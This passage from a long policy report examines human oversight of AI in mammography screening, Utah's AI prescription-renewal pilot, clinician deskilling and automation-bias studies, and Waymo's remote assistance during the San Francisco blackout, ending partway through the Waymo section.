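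Radiologists also act on things that aren't in the image. Of the 440 recalls at scores 1 to 9, 114 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A clinic that lets AI clear mammograms would have to send every woman with a symptom to a person, whatever her score. It would also need enough radiologists to take over when the software fails.

Lång and colleagues wrote in 2023 that leaving the final decision to a radiologist met established legal requirements, whereas using AI alone was ethically and legally uncertain. Vara's certificate allows the company to sell its system for this purpose, but it doesn't by itself establish who is responsible when the system clears a woman who has cancer.

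Based on results so far, removing the last human reader from low-risk mammograms would probably miss about one cancer that radiologists would have detected for every 5,000 women cleared. A program could more than make up for this if its radiologists spent the saved time on riskier cases, but not if it cut staff instead. A cautious program could start by having AI clear a random half of its low-risk mammograms while radiologists kept reading the other half, then compare interval cancers between the two groups. This comparison would need a very large number of women, since MASAI needed more than 100,000 to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and cancers are much rarer among women with low scores.

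## Medicine: Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

The MASAI researchers could estimate what a radiologist adds on low-risk mammograms because radiologists had read all of them. Utah had no comparable record when it began letting an AI system renew prescriptions in January 2026. It planned to build one in stages, with doctors checking every renewal at first and only a sample later. Doctronic, which runs the system, said tens of thousands of patients in Utah could use it in its first year, according to Fortune (2026). But seven months after the launch, doctors were still checking every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

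Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorize a prescription renewal. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive such rules so that a company can test a product. The trial's terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

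Suppose a man in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. He creates an account on Doctronic's website, proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle. The AI checks that the name on the label is his, reads the drug and dose, and searches Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. A chatbot then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests. The AI compares his answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or passes the case to a doctor. The renewal costs him $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

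The AI must escalate if Surescripts shows a different dose, if his answers conflict, if he may be having complications from the drug, or if the case falls outside the guidelines. He can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. But if the AI can't confirm his identity or read the label, the agreement requires only an apology and an email address for technical support, which isn't much help to someone with two pills left.

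Nobody in this process measures the patient's blood pressure. A comment quoted in Drug Topics (2026) notes that the pharmacist could measure it, though the agreement doesn't require this. The AI also lacks the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts lists what pharmacies have dispensed, whereas a medical record might show that the patient's kidneys are failing or that a hospital has told him to stop taking the drug.

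The Office still decided against requiring access to records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and that it note the reason if they refuse.

### Which drugs the AI can renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. According to the memorandum, the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine lab tests. The last exclusion isn't strict, because the list includes chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and the memorandum proposes a blood test for patients who renew it.

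A mistaken renewal of the allergy tablet loratadine will rarely hurt anyone, but renewing the blood thinner apixaban could kill a patient who has developed a bleeding ulcer. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Alan Smith, the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, as saying that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their health or circumstances have changed.

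In May the Office proposed stricter rules for the riskier drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list, and by July a drug of this kind was off it. Before each renewal of certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bruising, bleeding, other medicines and planned surgery, and send the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90. In effect, the AI would hand cases to a doctor more readily for the drugs that can do the most harm. The short first supply would also limit how long a mistake could continue.

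### Who is liable

A patient harmed by a renewal can sue Doctronic, because the agreement leaves all the patient's legal remedies in place. But the state won't act against the company for unlicensed practice, or discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who never dealt with the patient and whose license isn't at risk. This protects the doctor from becoming a "liability sponge", but it makes the company's liability more important.

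Doctronic tried to limit that liability in its terms of service, which asserted that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For someone who pays $4 per renewal, the cap would almost always be $200. In May, the Office called for the malpractice clause to be removed and wanted the cap lifted for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updated terms among the changes to the pilot. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* states that the program has malpractice insurance.

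### How doctors are supposed to step back

The agreement divides the release into three phases:

- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews each one afterward.
- **Phase three:** doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts often describe a stricter plan than the signed agreement. Medical Economics, for instance, reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can act alone in that class. The agreement has nine drug classes, so this would mean 2,250 reviews. But the signed text refers to 250 patients in total, as does *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law. Fierce Healthcare describes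 a looser phase two, in which the company checks only 10% of cases. The Office can amend the plan in writing, so these accounts may reflect changes.

The agreement names several things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing score for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds only that phase one must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins.

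### What 250 error-free cases can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the AI's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. An AI that makes a serious error in one renewal out of 200 would have a 29% chance of producing it. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For *n* error-free cases, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

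The last column of this table assumes 20,000 renewals a year, an invented but plausible figure given Doctronic's hopes.

| Error-free cases | 95% upper bound | Serious errors per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 48 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The true rate could be far below the bound. But a state that ends the review after 250 clean cases accepts that it might be as high as 1.2%.

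Whether that is low enough depends on the drug, and the simple handover rule gives a rough answer. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor. If the doctor never made mistakes, a 1.2% risk of a serious error would justify the visit whenever such an error cost more than $3,250. A mistake with an allergy tablet will hardly ever cost that much, so 250 cases are enough. Internal bleeding that puts a patient in the hospital can easily cost more. At a 0.1% risk, the break-even cost rises to $39,000, which is still low for an error that could kill someone.

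250 patients would provide weaker evidence than the formula suggests. In the pilot's early results, the AI recommended renewal in only 72% of cases, so 250 requests would yield about 180 renewals in which it could make this kind of error. That raises the bound to 1.7%. If the reviewing doctors noticed only half of the serious errors, the bound would rise to 3.3%. It would be weaker still for dangerous drugs that are rarely prescribed. If five of the 250 patients took blood thinners, five error-free renewals would rule out only error rates above 45% for those drugs.

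Phase two would tighten the bound on the error rate, but at some risk to patients. If the rate were 1.2%, about 12 of 1,000 renewals would go out with a serious error before a doctor reviewed them. A doctor who caught the error the next day could still phone the patient or the pharmacy in time to prevent much of the harm. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, though the state told the board in its reply that they must happen soon after the AI issues the prescription.

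In phase three, a 10% sample of 20,000 renewals a year would take 18 months to reach 3,000 cases, and a 5% sample would take three years. Sampling can reveal that the AI has become worse, but it can't help patients whose renewals nobody reviews. Those patients would depend on the AI's own escalations, the pharmacist and their own judgment. It would be safer to extend phase one to 3,000 renewals, with a separate minimum for blood thinners. At five minutes per review, that would take 250 hours of doctors' time, which is modest for a service meant for tens of thousands of people.

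### Results so far

In May the state published results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor approved without more information | 22 |
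| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor thus agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. The lower figure is fairer because the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, and might well have questioned some that the first had approved. But according to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so 91% may be close to the highest agreement rate any reviewer could achieve.

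The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a letter to the medical board that agreement is also an incomplete test of safety. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the doctor could easily agree with a dangerous renewal. Following some patients for a few months, or having an outside doctor interview them again, would be a better way to find such errors.

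About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risks at worst. An outside security test found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, but the Office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely.

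All of this is based on what Fierce Healthcare calls a small sample. The slow start also suggests that few patients took part. Phase one could have ended after 250 patients, so either fewer people than that had used the service in seven months, or the state had continued the reviews beyond the minimum. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and formed a working group with the medical board, whose September agenda included an update from the group. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October 2026, and the pilot could continue after that only if the Office granted an extension, which it can do once, for up to a year.

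Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it was too cautious. This would spare patients some needless delays. But these would be borderline cases that the AI used to pass to doctors, so its earlier record would be little evidence of how well it handles them. Doctors should restart their review for these cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes a commentary by Mello, who warns of a similar "scope creep", in which a vendor makes major changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

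### The harm of a lapsed prescription

Supporters point out that running out of medicine also harms patients. The Office's memorandum cites estimates that failure to take medicine as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. An AI available at night and in remote counties could prevent some of these deaths, but probably only a small share, because people also skip pills due to cost or side effects, which easier renewals won't change. The Office says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

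In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after the launch. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because without one patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing each renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the board and objected that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In a July letter that Public Citizen published, 11 organizations urged the national federation of medical boards to push its members to oppose such systems.

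Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, but that doesn't make their objections wrong. A better reply is that many human renewals don't meet the board's standard. According to the memorandum, doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Doctronic's chatbot may well ask more questions than a busy doctor. But the Office concedes that these comparisons aren't a complete defense, because a pharmacist may know the patient, and a full medical record matters most in chronic illness.

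Whether an AI renewal helps a patient depends on what the patient would have done otherwise. A man who would have gone without lisinopril for two months is probably better off with an AI renewal, even if the AI makes somewhat more mistakes than a doctor. But a patient whose doctor would have taken his blood pressure and noticed that his dose was too low could end up worse off by choosing the more convenient AI. Doctronic could learn which kind of patient it mostly serves by also asking patients how many pills they have left and whether they have a doctor who could renew the prescription in time.

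## Medicine: whether doctors can still catch the error

Utah's prescription pilot and Sweden's breast screening trial both rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gives reasons to doubt that people can keep doing this once most of the work is automated. Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants and aircraft, argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, but the operator now gets less practice. An operator who was once experienced may no longer be after years of watching a machine.

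Watching is difficult too. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she considered it "an impossible task" for the operator to judge whether a particular decision is right.

Her argument covers two separate problems, deskilling and automation bias. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. It does harm when the AI is switched off, crashes or hands over a case, so a radiologist who has lost some of her skill may do well until then. Automation bias does harm while the AI is running, and even a radiologist who has kept all her skill can approve the AI's mistake.

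### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

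*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centers were in a randomized trial, so they used the AI only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

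Doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), which means they found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI support. If they are right, the doctors' habits changed more than their skills declined. The researchers argue that the drop wasn't just due to time passing, because doctors this experienced wouldn't normally change much in a few months. For the same reason, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

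### Other explanations for the drop

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. If the additional patients had less serious complaints, doctors would have found fewer adenomas even if they looked just as carefully as before.

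Budzyń and colleagues reply that the drop persisted after they adjusted for age and sex, and that the second group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. This is a fair but incomplete answer. The reason for the colonoscopy was missing in more than a third of cases, so the researchers couldn't fully adjust for it. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

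The results from AI days are another reason for caution. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than their rate before they had the tool, though the difference could be due to chance. A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials, which the paper cites, found that AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 points. If nothing else had changed, the rate on AI days should have been about 36%. A change in patients would explain why the rates with and without AI were both low. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had made doctors detect less in the comparison group. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why the rate with AI was below the old rate without it, unless the tool made doctors careless on AI days too.

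A few doctors also account for much of the drop. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the 19 doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The women's results make up about two-thirds of the missing detections, and the men's decline could be due to chance. It's hard to see why sex would matter. Some of the women may have had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal. The researchers acknowledge that this may have happened at the two centers with the highest initial rates.

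It is also unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would have done. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, but there were so few that the true rate could have fallen by almost half without showing up in the study.

In a letter on the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor with a reliable AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply to this letter and other critics, the Polish researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

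### No lasting loss in Norway

A Norwegian study has since tested whether a loss of skill persists. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

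| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on AI-free days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI but weren't measurably better afterward. Their apparent improvement to 36.3% disappears after adjustment for differences among the patients.

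Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. This would fit the idea that the Polish doctors had become less vigilant. But the Norwegian study doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop from 28% to about 23%.

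A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide some deskilling. On balance, these studies make a large and permanent loss of skill unlikely among doctors who learned colonoscopy without AI. They don't show whether such doctors are less careful on a day when the AI is off, which is when a hospital would need them as a fallback.

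### When the AI gives wrong advice

Researchers can test for automation bias more directly by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

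Doctors who received unchanged advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. Doctors were not required to look at the advice, but about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

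Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The course may have helped, but it clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from the AI's errors. The trial also had no group without AI. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, since a doctor who ignored a wrong recommendation still went without a right one.

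The same problem affects a widely cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they got 20% right. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped substantially, though the experts still got most of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. Real screening systems make far fewer errors, and a radiologist with a patient's life at stake may be more careful.

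Studies that also test doctors without AI give a better idea of how much its errors harm their accuracy. In one that Sánchez cites, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal, but incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

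The British result is relevant to the Swedish trial, in which a single radiologist read each low-risk mammogram after seeing the AI's low score. If the score made radiologists look less carefully, they would have been less likely to catch cancers the AI missed than their usual performance suggests. The trial's reassuring overall results don't rule this out, because the AI missed so few cancers that even a large drop in radiologists' attention to those cases might not have noticeably changed the results.

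Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name implies. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and performed about equally badly in both cases. Replacing the AI with a senior colleague would therefore leave some of the problem in place.

### When doctors override good advice

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer. The usual evidence is a randomized trial of 50 American doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for doctors who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

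Some of the doctors may have seen the right answer and dismissed it, but Goh and colleagues didn't measure this. They also suggest that the doctors wrote poor prompts. A doctor who asks the AI a narrow question may never see the answer it would give if shown the whole case.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, supports the second explanation. It used the same cases and scoring, but its 70 doctors pasted the full case into a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. This version listed its diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, close to the AI's own 87%. These doctors also had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial, so the new design may not explain all of the improvement. Still, most of the gap disappeared even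 though the doctors were free to disagree with the AI.

Mistaken overrides remain a concern. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. It is strongest among highly trained experts. The magazine also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

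A calculation with invented numbers shows how rare such mistakes must be for a doctor's review to help. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and a doctor who reviews its answers corrects five of them. She improves the result only if she overturns fewer than five of the 90 correct answers, or one in 18. If a better AI gets only one case in 100 wrong and she still corrects half of its errors, she must overturn fewer than about one correct answer in 200. This illustrates Bainbridge's impossible task, because the reviewer has to become more selective as the AI improves, although she sees fewer errors to learn from.

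The calculation weights all errors equally, but in breast screening a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm. A clinic could therefore let any doctor add caution on her own but ask for a second opinion before she dismisses a strong warning.

### Forming a judgment first

Having doctors write down their own answer before they see the AI's might keep them from copying its errors. Everett and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning doctors to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. Those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better, by about nine points.

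Judging first may still be useful. The AI was usually right in these cases, so doctors gained by following it, and the trial was a weak test of whether judging first protects them from its errors. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. A trial with deliberately wrong advice, like the one in Pakistan, would be a better test.

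Everett and colleagues also found that when doctors went first and pasted their answers into the system along with the case, the AI tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The doctor's input sometimes influenced the model despite instructions to disregard it. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should have the AI answer before it receives the doctor's view, then hide its answer until the doctor has committed to her own.

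### Warnings and explanations

Another approach is to tell doctors when to be suspicious. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was averaged across three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

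This result is promising because the warnings take almost no time and leave the decision to the doctor. But people had inserted the errors, and other models may find those easier to spot than the errors a model makes by itself. If all four models have learned the same mistaken belief from similar training data, the light will be green despite the error. Qazi and colleagues also tested both cues together, so it isn't clear whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

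Explanations of the AI's reasoning seem less useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis can be more convincing than the diagnosis alone. Explanations probably help most when the doctor can check them quickly, for instance by looking at the spot the AI marked on an image.

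### Regular practice without AI

None of these measures would help a doctor who has to work without the AI. Bainbridge suggested that process plant operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduling periods with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separately recording how well doctors perform with and without it.

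Nobody appears to have tested whether this works in medicine, and the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. After AI was introduced, the doctors in the study still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, and they found fewer adenomas in those procedures than they had before. If the drop was real, ordinary work without AI wasn't enough to prevent it. Bainbridge wrote that operators develop knowledge through use and feedback, and a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually gets no feedback.

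Switching off the AI could also harm patients. If the AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 points, a hospital that did 100 colonoscopies a year without it for practice would miss adenomas in about eight more patients. Practice on recorded procedures with known results would avoid this harm and show doctors what they had overlooked. The hospital could also include cases that the AI gets wrong, which a doctor might otherwise see only a few times a year.

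Doctors in training probably need such practice most. Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Even the less experienced doctors in Norway had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend that trainees have regular sessions without AI and formal tests of their skills. A hospital that waits for clear proof of deskilling among experienced doctors could meanwhile train new doctors who never learn to work without the AI.

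## Driving: Waymo's remote assistants

A driver who has to take over from a self-driving car at 65 mph has much less time than a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis, who can usually take a few minutes. The car covers nearly 100 feet every second, and the driver may have been looking at her phone when the warning sounded. Waymo, the self-driving car unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, avoids this kind of handover. Its robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software can't determine what to do with enough confidence, the car sends a question to a remote assistant, who may be thousands of miles away.

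Between December 2025 and November 2026, this arrangement failed in three ways. In San Francisco, so many cars requested help at once that the assistants couldn't keep up. In Austin, an assistant gave a car the wrong answer. On California's freeways, cars drove into construction zones, apparently without requesting help.

### Who takes over, and how fast

Engineers sort automated cars into levels, partly by what they require of a person.

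| Kind of car | Who is the fallback | How fast that person must act |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2: helps a driver steer and brake | The driver, who watches the road throughout | At any moment, perhaps without warning |
| Level 3: drives itself in some conditions | The person in the driver's seat, who resumes driving when the car asks | Within seconds |
| Level 4: drives itself in certain areas or conditions | The car, which must stop safely by itself | Nobody has to take over |

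Level 3 automation puts the driver in the position of Bainbridge's idle operator. If the driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the road, a car at highway speed travels almost 500 feet in that time.

Waymo classifies its cars as Level 4, so they have to brake or swerve by themselves to prevent a crash, without relying on a remote assistant. The assistant answers questions that can wait a few seconds, such as whether a lane is closed.

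### How a car gets help

Suppose a Waymo car comes to a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and a February 2026 letter from Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, to Senator Edward Markey describe what happens next:

1. The car sends a question, for instance which lane the cones are meant to close. It keeps driving, slows down or stops while it waits.
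2. A program assigns the question to a free assistant with the right training for it.
3. The assistant looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. She can rewind the video.
4. She answers the question or tells the car which lane to use. In the hardest cases she proposes a path.
5. The car compares her advice with what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.
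6. The assistant moves on to the next question, which may come from a different car. If the first car still can't continue, Waymo sends someone to fetch it.

According to McNamara, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests for help by itself before an assistant answers. Assistants can't steer or brake the car. The nearest thing to an exception is a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

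Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 43 cars per assistant. Roughly half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The median network delay is 150 milliseconds in each direction for the American centers and 250 for those abroad. An answer takes seconds on average, including the time the assistant spends reading and typing.

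An assistant can serve this many cars only if few need help at once, which is usually the case. Whether a car in Phoenix encounters unusual traffic cones, for example, has no effect on whether a car in Los Angeles does.

### San Francisco: nobody free to answer

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits at the intersection until someone answers.

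Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals went dark at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the next five hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

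Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and other accounts reported these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours, so the average car made about two such stops. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining 60 or so, people had to move it.

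The cars had requested help, but the assistants weren't free. There is no sign that they gave bad answers. This was a correlated failure, because one power cut caused hundreds of cars to send the same question within an hour.

Waits can grow long even when questions arrive only modestly faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants can answer 40 questions a minute and the cars send 50. After half an hour, 300 questions are waiting, and a car that asks then will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers each question separately might clear a car to go while the car in front is still waiting.

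Waymo's hotline for first responders also failed. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, as saying that her staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

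Police officers and firefighters then become the fallback, although Waymo doesn't employ them. Carroll calls this "default roadside assistance". It can also happen without a blackout. In March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer had to drive a Waymo car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### Why a safe stop became a hazard

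For a single car, stopping is a sensible default. If the car can't tell whether cross traffic will give way, a wrong guess could kill someone, while stopping for ten seconds does almost no harm. Other drivers can go around it, and an assistant soon answers.

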